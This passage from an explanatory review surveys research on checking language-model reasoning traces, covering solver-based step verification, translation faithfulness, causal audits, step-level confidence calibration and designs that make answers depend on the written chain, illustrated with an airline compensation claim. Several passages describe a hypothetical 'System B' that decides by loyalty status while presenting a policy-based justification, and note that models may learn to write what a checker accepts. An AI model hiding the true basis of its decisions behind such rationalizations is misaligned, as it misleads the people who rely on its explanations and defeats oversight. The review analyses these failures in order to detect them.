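
### Letting the model write only valid steps

A system can prevent invalid steps rather than look for them afterwards. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool called LogicGuide. The model first rewrites the facts and rules of a problem in formal notation and states the goal to be proved. Whenever it opens a block marked as an inference, a theorem prover lists every conclusion that follows in one step from what has been established so far. LogicGuide then blocks any token that would not continue one of those conclusions. The model chooses which conclusion to draw and adds a sentence in ordinary English after it.

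On one set of logic puzzles, LogicGuide raised the accuracy of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, from chance to about 80%. GPT-3 also improved from 61.6% to 80.0% on 60 problems closer to the airline case, about which actions a set of calendar rules permits. With the tool, the models declined to answer 78% of the time when no further valid conclusions were available. Without it, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined in 9% of its answers and GPT-3 never did.

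Poesia and colleagues found that models sometimes drew one valid conclusion after another without reaching the goal. The guarantee of validity also applies only after the model has put the problem into formal notation. LogicGuide checks that the notation is well formed, but can't check whether it matches the English. LLaMA 13B, a weaker model, often used inconsistent notation on the puzzles where the OpenAI models gained most, and LogicGuide lowered its accuracy there.

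### Translating each step into logic

Most people would rather read a trace in ordinary language, so later systems let the model write freely and translate its steps. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, process each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula of first-order logic, which can express "all", "some", "and", "not" and "if".
2. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together, checks whether the new formula contradicts what the trace has established.
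3. If it doesn't, the solver checks whether the formula follows from what the trace has established.
4. If it doesn't follow, the language model looks for extra premises in the source documents or common sense, and the solver tries again.
5. Optionally, a language model judges whether those extra premises are acceptable.

A step can fail because it contradicts earlier steps, because the system can't find premises that support it (Feng and colleagues call such a step "ungrounded"), or because the system can't translate it.

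Take the step from P2 to I, again without P3. Let $k$ be the cause of the delay, $S(x)$ mean that $x$ is a crew shortage, and $E(x)$ mean that $x$ is extraordinary. P2 becomes $S(k)$, and I becomes $\neg E(k)$. To test whether I follows, the solver assumes the opposite, $E(k)$, and looks for a way to make it true together with $S(k)$. It finds one, a crew shortage that is extraordinary, so I doesn't follow. The language model then searches the policy and proposes P3:

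$$\forall x\,\big(S(x) \rightarrow \neg E(x)\big)$$

Applied to $k$, this means that if $k$ is a crew shortage, it is not extraordinary. Since $S(k)$ is true, $E(k)$ must be false, which contradicts the solver's assumption. So statement I follows, and the output lists P3 as a premise that the reader has to accept.

The search for extra premises has a loophole, because the model could propose the step itself as a premise. In Feng and colleagues' worked example, the first step is that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the system finds an identical premise for it. This is harmless because the question states those facts. But a system could also support the step "the delay had no extraordinary cause" by adding it as a premise, and the solver would accept the step. Only the judgement in stage 5 guards against this.

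They tested VeriCoT on traces by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Problems | Traces that passed | Correct answers among these | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

Passing is good evidence of a correct answer for logic puzzles but weak evidence for biomedical questions, where the figures imply that about 80% of the traces that failed also had correct answers. A failed check on these questions mostly means that the system couldn't complete the argument. When the model saw the errors and revised its traces, more of them passed (60.1% for the puzzles and 25.2% for tax law), but the share of correct answers changed by less than two percentage points. The revised traces may be better explanations, or the model may have become better at writing what the solver accepts.

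*VeriCoT* checks finished traces, so an early error can spread before anyone finds it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it. The model must state the facts it uses, any background assumption such as "a father is a parent", and its new conclusion. If the step scores too low, the model receives a short description of the problem and tries again from that point. With GPT-4o-mini on tax law, the share of steps that failed the check dropped from 32.6% to 10.8%, and accuracy rose from 60.3% to 73.2%. With Gemini 2.5, the share of failed steps on the same problems rose from 55.0% to 68.4%, and accuracy barely changed. Gemini's share of failed steps also rose on two of the other seven sets of problems. Overall, 133 of 168 comparisons improved, but many of them measure what the solver accepts, which the system also selects for.

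A valid step can still add nothing, like the steps in early entailment trees that repeated a premise. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) therefore also checks whether each step adds something new and uses the result as a reward in training.

### A valid formula with the wrong meaning

A solver checks formulas, not sentences. Suppose the policy states only that some crew shortages are not extraordinary. The correct translation is

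$$\exists x\,\big(S(x) \wedge \neg E(x)\big)$$

which means that there is at least one such shortage. From this, nothing follows about the shortage that delayed this flight. But if the model translates the sentence as $\forall x\,(S(x) \rightarrow \neg E(x))$, meaning that no crew shortage is extraordinary, the solver will prove that the delay had no extraordinary cause. The proof has no flaw, and yet the policy doesn't support the conclusion.

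Poesia and colleagues saw LLaMA 13B make this kind of mistake, translating "some X are Y" as "X implies Y". In their multi-step puzzles, though, translation errors usually left the model unable to prove anything. Only 1.6% of the solutions formally derived a wrong answer, mostly because the model dropped a "not". Those puzzles use short, regular sentences, so the rate could be higher for an airline's terms and conditions.

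People can also misread formulas. In the *VeriCoT* example, the system adds the general premise that someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, so Charlie, who was born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. Feng and colleagues write that the solver would have found a contradiction if the trace had claimed Charlie was "at most 15". It would not have, because the formula sets only an upper limit, and a person of 15 or younger is also at most 18. The claim is false, since anyone born in 2005 was 17 or 18 in 2023, but the solver could only find it unsupported, not contradictory.

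There are several partial checks on translation. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. This catches inconsistent translations but can miss an error that is translated consistently. The wrong formula above would come back as "no crew shortage is extraordinary", which translates into the same wrong formula. The method also checks separately whether the original sentence and the one translated back imply each other, which could catch this error because "some are not" does not imply "none are".

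*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) instead generates test statements from the original sentence and checks whether the formula implies exactly the ones it should. A useful test here would be "this crew shortage is not extraordinary", which the wrong formula implies and the correct one does not. Using such tests to guide translation produced 47% fewer formulas that had drifted from the original meaning. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, match the original and formal versions phrase by phrase, which would pair "some" with $\forall$ and expose the error directly. Their benchmark contains 4,982 such links across 460 items, each judged in light of the surrounding mathematics and its unstated conventions.

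### Claims about cause and effect

Many arguments depend on claims about what causes what, such as P2, and a solver can't confirm these from the meaning of the words. Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, break such claims into smaller ones. Their system answers questions about whether a change in one thing makes another more or less likely:

1. A language model identifies the cause and the outcome in the question.
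2. It proposes effects of the cause, then effects of those effects, labelling each arrow "increases" or "decreases". At each level it keeps the two that seem most likely to lead to the outcome.
3. The system discards chains that conflict with the question. For each arrow in the remaining chains, a language model judges whether changing the first item would change the second.
4. The system adds up the evidence for "more" and "less". If the result is weak and a language model that reads the same evidence disagrees, the language model's answer wins.

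The score of a chain $p$ is the product of the scores $V(e)$ of its arrows,

$$S(p) = \prod_{e \in p} V(e)$$

and the system drops chains that score below 0.6. Two "decreases" arrows in the same chain cancel out, as two minus signs do.

On 200 medical questions, Mistral-7B's accuracy was 43.5% when it answered directly and 74.5% with this method, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 66% to 67%. Guessing would score about 50%. Lan and colleagues report the best of several attempts, which makes the figures hard to interpret. The medical labels also come from statistical associations in patient records, so a model can match them without identifying causes.

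Their own case study shows how much the method depends on the model that judges the arrows. The question is whether a patient who has noticed no new fatigue or muscle aches is more or less likely to have Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. The system correctly answers "less", using three chains:

- No symptoms decreases overall health, which increases the probability of Chagas. (Less likely.)
- No symptoms increases risk factors, which increase the probability of Chagas. (More likely.)
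- No symptoms increases risk factors, which increase the probability of infection, which decreases the probability of Chagas. (Less likely.)

Neither chain for "less" makes sense. One assumes that a lack of symptoms worsens a patient's health, and the other that infection makes an infectious disease less likely. Yet their arrows scored between about 0.9 and 1.0. A reader can see at once from the explicit chains that something is wrong, which the answer "less" alone would not show. But the chains passed the automatic audit, and the answer is counted as correct in the accuracy figures.

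### Logical support and causal influence

The arrows in *Causal-Audit* describe causes in the world, rather than which steps of a trace caused the model to write later ones. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) defines one step as a direct cause of a later one if removing the earlier step and keeping everything else would change the later step's content.

Mukherjee and colleagues also define a step's premises by deleting earlier steps, but they ask whether a reader could still verify the step, not whether the model would still write it. The two tests can therefore produce different graphs of the same trace.

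Suppose a claim form has a field that reads "Delay: 4 hours". The model calculates from the scheduled and actual arrival times that the flight was more than three hours late, then writes that the claim is payable. The calculation is correct and the conclusion depends on it logically, so the support graph has an arrow from the calculation to the conclusion. But if the model took the delay from the form field, deleting the calculation would change nothing, and the influence graph would not have that arrow. System B's support graph is flawless, even though the system decides by loyalty status and none of P1 to P4 influenced the answer.

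A step can also influence a model in a way unrelated to what the step logically supports. In one puzzle with odd rules, GPT-3.5 Turbo used LogicGuide to validly derive that Sam, a snake, was a sheep. The model then stated that this contradicted Sam being a snake and stopped, so the valid step affected the outcome by ending the reasoning.

*ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the two kinds of graph for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on competition maths problems. One graph recorded how steps relate in the text, and the other recorded how much hiding each step from the model's attention changed its predictions for later steps. The measured influences predicted the links in the text better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that chose the nearest earlier steps. Some of the mismatch may be measurement error, because distance between steps adds noise. The links in the text also include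 relations other than logical support. Even so, the result gives little reason to assume that a graph drawn from the text also shows how the model used its steps.

### Inferences that resist formal checking

An argument that generalises or infers the best explanation can have true premises and a false conclusion, so a solver will rightly reject it as a deduction. The usual repair is to add a premise that makes the step valid, such as "if the weather was clear, the aircraft was sound and two crew members were missing, then a crew shortage caused the delay". All the doubt about the inference is then doubt about the new premise. This helps because readers can see exactly what they would have to accept. It doesn't show that they should accept the premise, since any argument can be made valid this way.

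In the *VeriCoT* results, unsupported steps were the most common reason for failure. When the system added common-sense premises, a language model judged 84% to 93% of them acceptable, depending on the type of problem, and 77% to 81% of them necessary. Letting the model revise its trace reduced the number of unsupported steps but did little for steps that the system couldn't translate. Poesia and colleagues also think ordinary language is often too ambiguous to translate faithfully, and expect better results in fields such as law, where arguments have a more regular structure.

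Several weaker checks remain. A program can redo a calculation or confirm that a quotation appears in the source. To test a generalisation, it can search past claims for a crew shortage that the airline did treat as extraordinary. To test whether an explanation is the best one, a second model or a person can propose rival causes and look for evidence of them in the records. A solver may also reach its limits, so *LogicTrack* gives partial credit to steps that the solver can neither prove nor refute. A step that is still in doubt needs a probability instead of a pass or a fail.

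If the policy never defines "extraordinary", no solver can determine whether a crew shortage qualifies. But if the graph includes P3, readers can at least see which sentence to ask about when they consult someone who knows how the airline applies its rules.

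## How can confidence be assessed at each step?

When a solver can't settle a step, a probability can show how doubtful the step is. But people use "confidence" for at least four different quantities, and a figure that is right for one can be badly wrong for another.

| Quantity | In the airline case |
|---|---|
| Step confidence | If P2 and P3 are true, how likely is it that the delay had no extraordinary cause? |
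| Chain soundness | How likely is it that P1 to P4 are all true and both inferences are valid? |
| Answer confidence | How likely is it that the claim is payable? |
| Repeat rate | How often would the model write P3 again if it started from the same point? |

Step confidence in an inference is conditional on its premises, so it can be close to 1 even when the premises are doubtful. For a premise such as P3, step confidence is the chance that the model has read the policy correctly. The repeat rate describes the model, not the policy, so a model that misreads the policy in the same way every time has a repeat rate of 100% for a false step.

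### Adding up the doubt

The chance that every claim in a chain is true is the product of each claim's probability given the earlier ones:

$$P(S_1 \wedge \dots \wedge S_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(S_i \mid S_1, \dots, S_{i-1})$$

If P1 to P4 are independent and have probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, the chance that all four are true is 0.838.

There is also a guarantee that doesn't need independence. Call one minus a claim's probability its doubt. If premises $S_1, \dots, S_n$ validly imply a conclusion $C$, then

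$$P(C) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - P(S_i)\big)$$

The doubts about the airline premises are 0.01, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, which add up to 0.17, so the probability that the claim is payable is at least 0.83. Philosophers associate this way of calculating the bound with Ernest Adams, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Suppes with establishing it first, in 1966.

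In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) uses a matchbox to prove that the doubt about a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. Two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in a box of length 1, must overlap by at least 0.7. If their lengths are the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true, so the doubt about the pair is at most 0.1 + 0.2. The conclusion of a valid argument is true whenever all its premises are, so it is at least as probable as the premises taken together.

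If an inference is itself uncertain, its uncertainty must be added to the sum too. One way to do this is to move the uncertainty into an added premise, as in the previous section. Kyburg (2013), in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, accepts that this is always possible in principle, but objects that it doesn't reflect how people argue and takes a lot of computation.

Small doubts add up quickly. Twenty independent steps at 0.98 have only a 0.67 chance of all being true. If the steps may not be independent, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability is 0.60, and at fifty steps it falls to zero. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) points out that fifty such premises can even contradict one another. In a lottery with fifty tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" is 98% likely to be true of each ticket, but it can't be true of all fifty.

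The simple sum is too high for a trace that cites more support than it needs. Suppose two documents each state that a crew shortage caused the delay, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. Counting both adds 0.20 to the total doubt, although either document would be enough. A refined version of the theorem gives each premise a weight of $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest set of premises that includes it and whose removal would make the argument fail. Here the argument fails only if both documents are removed, so each has a weight of one half and together they add 0.10.

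### Errors that occur together

Errors in a chain often share a cause. P1 and P2 might both come from one incident report, and if someone filed it under the wrong flight, both could be false. For twenty steps at 0.98, the chance that all are true is 0.60 if no two errors ever coincide, 0.67 if the errors are independent, and 0.98 if the steps are always all true or all false together. So the individual figures alone leave a wide range. (A Bayesian network records such dependencies explicitly, and a later section describes systems that reason with one.)

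Shared errors raise the chance that the whole chain is sound, but they also make checking less useful. If a model misreads "extraordinary", it may repeat the misreading each time it is asked whether P3 is right, so ten agreeing answers would provide little more evidence than one.

An unsound chain can still lead to the right answer. A mechanical fault might have caused the delay instead of a crew shortage, which makes P2 false, but the claim is still payable if the airline treats such faults as ordinary. In general,

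$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{unsound}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{unsound})$$

If a chain has a 0.838 probability of being sound, and half of unsound chains still reach the right answer, then confidence in the answer is 0.919. Someone who reads 0.919 as the probability that the reasoning is correct would underestimate the risk of a flaw by half, at 0.081 instead of 0.162.

### Judging each step from the steps before it

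You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, present a method, ARES, that carries doubt along a chain. (An earlier workshop version called it Reasoning Entailment Stability.) It needs a probability for each starting premise and a checker, usually a language model, that estimates how likely it is that a set of claims implies another claim. ARES then does the following many times:

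1. It includes each starting premise at random, with that premise's probability.
2. It asks the checker how strongly the included claims support the next step.
3. It includes that step at random, with the probability the checker gave, and moves on to the step after it.

A step's score is the average of the checker's probabilities over all runs. Suppose the checker gives 1 when everything a step needs is present and 0 otherwise. In the airline case, the step that the delay had no extraordinary cause then scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the conclusion scores 0.838. This is the same product as before, because ARES draws the starting premises independently. ARES therefore doesn't account for an incident report that could make P1 and P2 false together.

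You et al. tested ARES with two checkers, GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen3-4B. The scores below account for both missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Test | ARES, GPT-4o-mini | Best rival | ARES, Qwen3-4B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chains with a rule removed | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.723 | 0.521 |
| Recipes with an item removed | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.601 |
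| Long reasoning traces (DeltaBench) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.498 | 0.579 |
| Solutions with altered steps (PRMBench) | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.675 |

ARES made its large gains on the logic chains, which You et al. built so that one missing rule would undermine every later step that relied on it. In one chain, the model used a rule that didn't exist to derive "SG", then used a genuine rule to get from "SG" to "C6". A language model that judged the whole chain at once accepted the second step. ARES gave both steps a score of 0, rejecting the second because it had already discarded "SG". On the two sets of more natural traces, ARES was about level with the best rival when it used GPT-4o-mini, and behind it when it used Qwen3-4B, which too readily accepted steps that didn't follow. You et al. add that propagated errors are rarer in natural traces and that annotators don't always mark them.

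ARES also comes with a statistical guarantee. For a chain of ten steps, 265 runs are enough to give a 90% probability that every score is within 0.1 of the average the same checker would give over endless runs. If the checker wrongly treats storms as never extraordinary, more runs won't correct that mistake. The tests measured how well a cut-off separated good steps from bad ones, but not whether steps that scored 0.8 were right 80% of the time.

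### Where the figures come from

ARES takes its probabilities from a checker. Researchers can also try to get them from the model that wrote the trace, in four main ways.

The cheapest is to use the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. These depend on wording as well as content. A model might be certain that the flight was over three hours late but undecided between "more than three hours late" and "delayed by over three hours", which would lower the probability of either phrase. One popular measure, DeepConf, avoids the chosen token altogether and looks at how sharply the model favoured its top candidates. If $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token at position $i$, the score is

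$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

A higher score means a sharper preference. With $k = 5$, the score is 1.6 when five tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, and 3.7 when one token has a probability of 96% and the other four have 1% each. Because scores can exceed 1, they aren't probabilities, and someone has to choose how to convert them into probabilities.

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small network to predict from these scores alone, without the text, whether a trace would reach the right answer. The scores near the end of a trace were generally the most informative. The network is useful for choosing among many traces, but because it learned from final answers, it estimates confidence in the answer and can't identify which step is wrong.

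Probes read the model's internal activity. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2026) built pairs of traces that were identical up to a certain step, after which one continued with a true step and the other with a false one. In a trace about whether coral is an animal, the true step was that coral polyps catch plankton with their tentacles, and the false one was that they photosynthesise using yellow algae. The best probes told true steps from false ones with up to 85% accuracy. Such direct evidence about steps is rare, but the researchers tested the calibration of their confidence figures on final answers to questions without any reasoning steps.

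Resampling, described earlier as a test of whether an answer depends on a step, can also measure the repeat rate, which is how often the model's new continuations are consistent with the original step. A high rate may come from knowledge or from a misreading that the model keeps repeating. If the rate is low, that may only mean the model had several good ways to continue.

The simplest way is to ask the model. The prompts in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ask for a number from 0 to 1, a digit from 0 to 9, or one of "low", "medium" and "high". All of them ask about the answer, not about each step. It also matters when a model is asked. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that before a model has reasoned, it can only estimate how often it succeeds on such a question, whereas afterwards it can judge the particular answer it has written.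 (A later section discusses rewards that train models to give calibrated figures.)

Users of a commercial model often see only its text. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) estimates confidence in each step from generated traces alone. When models used these estimates to correct their own mistakes, they succeeded up to 13.5% more often than with feedback on the answer only. So rough confidence estimates for each step can be useful even before anyone has shown that they are calibrated.

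### Measuring calibration

To test calibration, researchers sort predictions into groups with similar stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$, and $n$ is the total. If the model gives 100 steps 80% confidence each and 70 of them are right, that group is off by 10 percentage points.

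An estimator can have a low ECE without helping readers find doubtful steps. Suppose half of an airline model's steps copy facts from flight records and are always right, while the other half interpret the policy and are right 60% of the time. One estimator gives every step 80% confidence. Another gives the facts 100% and the interpretations 60%. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second shows that the interpretations are more likely to be wrong.

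The two estimators differ on two other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the step was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better. It is 0.16 for the first estimator and 0.12 for the second. The AUC, also used for the probe scores reported earlier, is here the chance that a correct step gets a higher probability than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.50 for the first estimator, no better than guessing, and 0.81 for the second.

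All these measures require knowing which predictions were right, and for individual steps that usually means paying people to label them. Many studies use the final answer instead. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that the ECE of token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the start of a trace to 0.312 at step 7. The paper had no labels for steps, so it compared each step's token probabilities with whether the final answer was right. A correct early step would therefore count as an error if a later mistake made the final answer wrong. The rise does not establish that models become more overconfident in their steps as they go on, and the paper warns against reading its results as evidence about single steps.

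### A running average of confidence

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, wanted a score that would remember early doubts. From each step, their method picks out the tokens most strongly related to the previous step and averages the probabilities the model gave them. This gives a figure $q_i$ for the step, which the method blends with the score so far:

$$p_i = \delta q_i + (1 - \delta)\,p_{i-1}$$

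The score starts at $p_1 = q_1$, and its last value is the estimate for the answer. The weight $\delta$ worked best between about 0.2 and 0.6.

This score is an average, so unlike the product, it doesn't fall just because the chain gets longer. Twenty steps at 0.98 leave it at 0.98, although the chance that all of them hold could be 0.67. The effect of a bad step also fades. With $\delta = 0.4$, a step at 0.10 lowers a score of 0.98 to 0.63, but five more steps at 0.98 bring it back to 0.95. If the argument needs the bad step, and 0.10 really is the chance that it is true, the chain has at most a 10% chance of being sound.

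The method did well at estimating answer confidence. On maths problems from China's university entrance exam, its ECE was 3.6% with Qwen3-8B and 5.1% with Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10.1% and 9.5% for the best of six other methods. On a set of questions about causes and effects, it was also the best with Qwen (5.1%), but with Gemma its ECE was 11.0%, slightly worse than the best alternative. The explanation may be that many flawed chains still reach the right answer. If so, a score that always counted early doubt in full would underestimate how likely answers are to be correct. These results give no reason to use the score to judge whether a chain is sound.

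In *Confidence over Time*, Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) argue that any single score hides how confidence changed during a response. They search for patterns over time that distinguish the confidence records of correct responses from those of incorrect ones.

### Do a model's words match its internal confidence?

A reader of a trace sees phrases such as "probably" and "it must be", not token probabilities. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether that language matches three internal estimates: Recurrent Confidence Chain, DeepConf and resampling. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. In the examples it received, a sentence with "probably" was worth about 0.69 and "The answer is 100" was worth 1. If $D$ is the decisiveness of a step and $C$ is an internal estimate,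 the match is

$$1 - |D - C|$$

The study covered seven models and five sets of questions on maths, science, law and other subjects. The table shows the average matches for the two models with full results, adjusted so that each part of a model's confidence range counts equally. The last column shows how closely decisiveness and the internal estimate rose and fell together from step to step, averaged across models and tasks.

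| Internal estimate | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B | Correlation with decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Confidence Chain | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.210 |
| DeepConf | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.445 |
| Resampling | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.163 |

Gani and colleagues call the match moderate, which may overstate it. Two unrelated numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would have an average match of 0.67, about the same as the resampling row. The DeepConf row also depends on the researchers' choice to divide the score by 8 to convert it into a number between 0 and 1. On that scale, a model that gave one token 96% and four others 1% each would have a "confidence" of only 0.46. A different divisor would change the match even if the model stayed the same. The correlations depend less on such choices, and they are weak for two of the three estimates.

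The estimates also disagreed with one another. For QwQ-32B on Humanity's Last Exam, average confidence was 0.82 by one estimate, 0.70 by another and 0.61 by the third. So the model may have no single internal confidence for its words to match.

Training models to reason worsened the match between how decisive they sound and how confident they are. After such training, Llama 3.1 8B sounded much less decisive on graduate-level questions (0.46 instead of 0.80), while its confidence by Recurrent Confidence Chain rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Gani and colleagues conclude that the model learned to sound cautious without being less confident. Part of the drop in decisiveness may instead come from questions such as "Wait, is that right?", which reasoning models often write. In the judge's instructions, a pair of questions had a decisiveness score of just 0.011, but a question contains no claim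 for the model to be confident about. Scoring only the steps that make a claim would show how much of the drop remains.

Prompting models to express their uncertainty honestly tended to improve accuracy but barely changed how well their words matched their internal state. Even a perfect match would not show that a step is correct. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered only 6% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam correctly, and a model that is confident in a wrong step would mislead readers even if it reported that confidence accurately.

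### Removing the evidence

Another way to test a stated confidence is to ask whether the evidence justifies it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, have a model write a trace in which each step cites passages from the source and can state a confidence $o$. A separate model, the verifier, then estimates the probability that the source supports the step, once with the full text ($p_1$) and once with the cited passages blanked out ($p_0$). The audit compares two amounts of information:

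$$\text{required} = \text{KL}(o \,\|\, p_0) \qquad \text{observed} = \text{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)$$

The function $\text{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far probability $a$ is from probability $b$. The audit flags the step if the observed amount is smaller than the required amount.

Suppose the airline model states P3 with 0.95 confidence and cites a clause of the policy. The verifier gives P3 a probability of 0.60 with the clause and 0.30 without it. Moving from 0.30 to 0.95 requires 0.96 units of information, but the clause supplies only 0.19, so the audit flags P3 as overconfident.

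The test is less demanding than the formula makes it look. When $o$ and $p_1$ are both above $p_0$, as they are here, the audit flags a step exactly when $p_1$ is below $o$, whatever the value of $p_0$. A step can therefore pass when its evidence is irrelevant. If the verifier gives 0.95 with and without the clause, and the model also states 0.95, both amounts are zero and the step passes. Reporting $p_1 - p_0$ as well would show whether the cited passage changed the verifier's probability.

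In their experiments, Karim and colleagues used a fixed target of 75% in place of each step's stated confidence:

| Task | Traces that passed | Correct answers among these | Correct answers among flagged traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a value, shorter text | 54.8% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Recalling a value, longer text | 68.6% | 99.5% | 63.7% |
| Reading comprehension | 21.1% | 83.3% | 61.5% |

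Passing the audit was a good sign, especially when the model had to recall a value from far back in a long text, but a flag was often uninformative. In the shorter recall task, the audit flagged 45% of the traces, and nearly all of them had the right answer. In reading comprehension, it flagged almost 80%.

The audit withholds evidence from the verifier, not from the model that wrote the trace. It can therefore show that a clause supports P3, but not that the model used the clause. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a post-hoc justification could pass. System B decides by loyalty status, yet its justification would pass whenever the policy happened to support its argument.

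### Outside mathematics

Researchers often test confidence on maths problems because a program can check the answer. But even in maths, most of the calibration results above concern final answers, so the calibration of confidence in individual steps is largely untested.

Calibration holds for a particular mix of questions. With Gemma 3 12B, the expected calibration error of Recurrent Confidence Chain was more than twice as high on questions about causes as on maths. An airline couldn't assume that confidence scores calibrated on exam problems would stay calibrated on compensation claims, which depend on interpreting a policy as well as on calculations.

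It may also be unclear what would make a step correct. Edgington argues that any proposition can have a probability, such as that Goya painted a certain picture, because a probability can express a degree of belief. By that standard, a model can reasonably give P3 a probability of 80%. But we can test that figure only by comparing it with an outcome. If the policy doesn't define "extraordinary", the 80% might be the share of staff who would agree with P3, or the chance that a court would. These could be quite different, and a model might be calibrated for only one of them.

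The outcomes an airline records would also be a biased sample, because passengers appeal against refusals but rarely against payments. If a model wrongly treated storms as ordinary and paid those claims, its errors would rarely be discovered, and its confidence in those steps would look better calibrated than it was. To correct for this, the airline would have to pick claims at random, including ones it had paid, and have someone who knows the policy check every step.

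## Can a system be built so that the answer comes only from the written chain?

A trace can have clear links and well-calibrated confidence figures and still have no effect on the answer. Designers can rule this out for part of a system by controlling what each component receives. Suppose one component reads the question $x$ and writes the chain $e$, and another receives only the chain and gives the answer $y$. Then

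$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\,p(y \mid e)$$

As in the e-SNLI experiment described earlier, the last factor is $p(y \mid e)$ instead of $p(y \mid x, e)$, so the question can affect the answer only through the chain. If the component that decides airline claims receives only P1 to P4, it can't use the loyalty status, and it can get the length of the delay only from P1. Causal dependence therefore holds by construction for the last stage.

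The design guarantees nothing about $p(e \mid x)$, because the chain is usually written by an ordinary language model with access to the whole claim. The design also restricts only the input to the last component, which can still use what it learned in training. For example, a language model given the line "water boils at 90°C at sea level" may still answer 100°C. Several designs use a calculator or a theorem prover for the last stage because neither has learned facts that could replace those in the chain.

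### Translating the question into a program

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split a task into two stages. A language model translates the question into a chain that contains a program, and a deterministic solver runs the program to get the answer. For the airline claim, the chain might look like this:

```
# How many hours late was the flight?
delay = 4
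# What caused the delay?
cause = "crew shortage"
# Which causes are extraordinary?
extraordinary = {"storm", "volcanic ash"}
# Is the claim payable?
payable = delay > 3 and cause not in extraordinary
```

Changing the 4 to a 1 changes the answer, with no need for an experiment to confirm it. But Python ignores every line that starts with "#", so those lines, which are the easiest for a passenger to read, could all be wrong without affecting the result. A model could also write `payable = True` as the last line, and the answer would then come from the program but not from any reasoning in it.

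Lyu and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets from four domains, and it beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of them. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system, in which a language model translates a logic problem into symbols and a solver derives the answer. According to the paper, the reasoning is sure to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition conflates faithfulness with correctness. If the model mistranslates the problem, the solver's answer still depends entirely on the formulas, so the last stage is as faithful as before, but the answer is no longer sure to fit the original problem.

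### Choosing premises, then drawing a conclusion

Solvers need formal input. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, keep everything in ordinary language and use a language model for both halves of each step:

1. The selection module receives the question and a list of known facts, and picks a few of the facts.
2. The inference module receives only the selected facts and writes one new fact that follows from them.
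3. The system adds the new fact to the list and repeats the process. The last new fact is the answer.

The inference module never receives the question, so it can't work out the answer directly and then write something to match. The selection module can't invent facts, because it only scores each fact on the list, and the system takes the highest-scoring one. The researchers chose this method because the module often invented facts when it could write freely.

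With a language model of 7 billion parameters, this method answered 58.8% of questions correctly across ten sets of logic tasks. The same model scored 41.3% with chain-of-thought and 2.9% when it answered directly. The 2.9% figure exaggerates the method's advantage, because an answer counted only if it matched the expected wording exactly. When the model only had to choose among options, it scored 57.3% without any reasoning.

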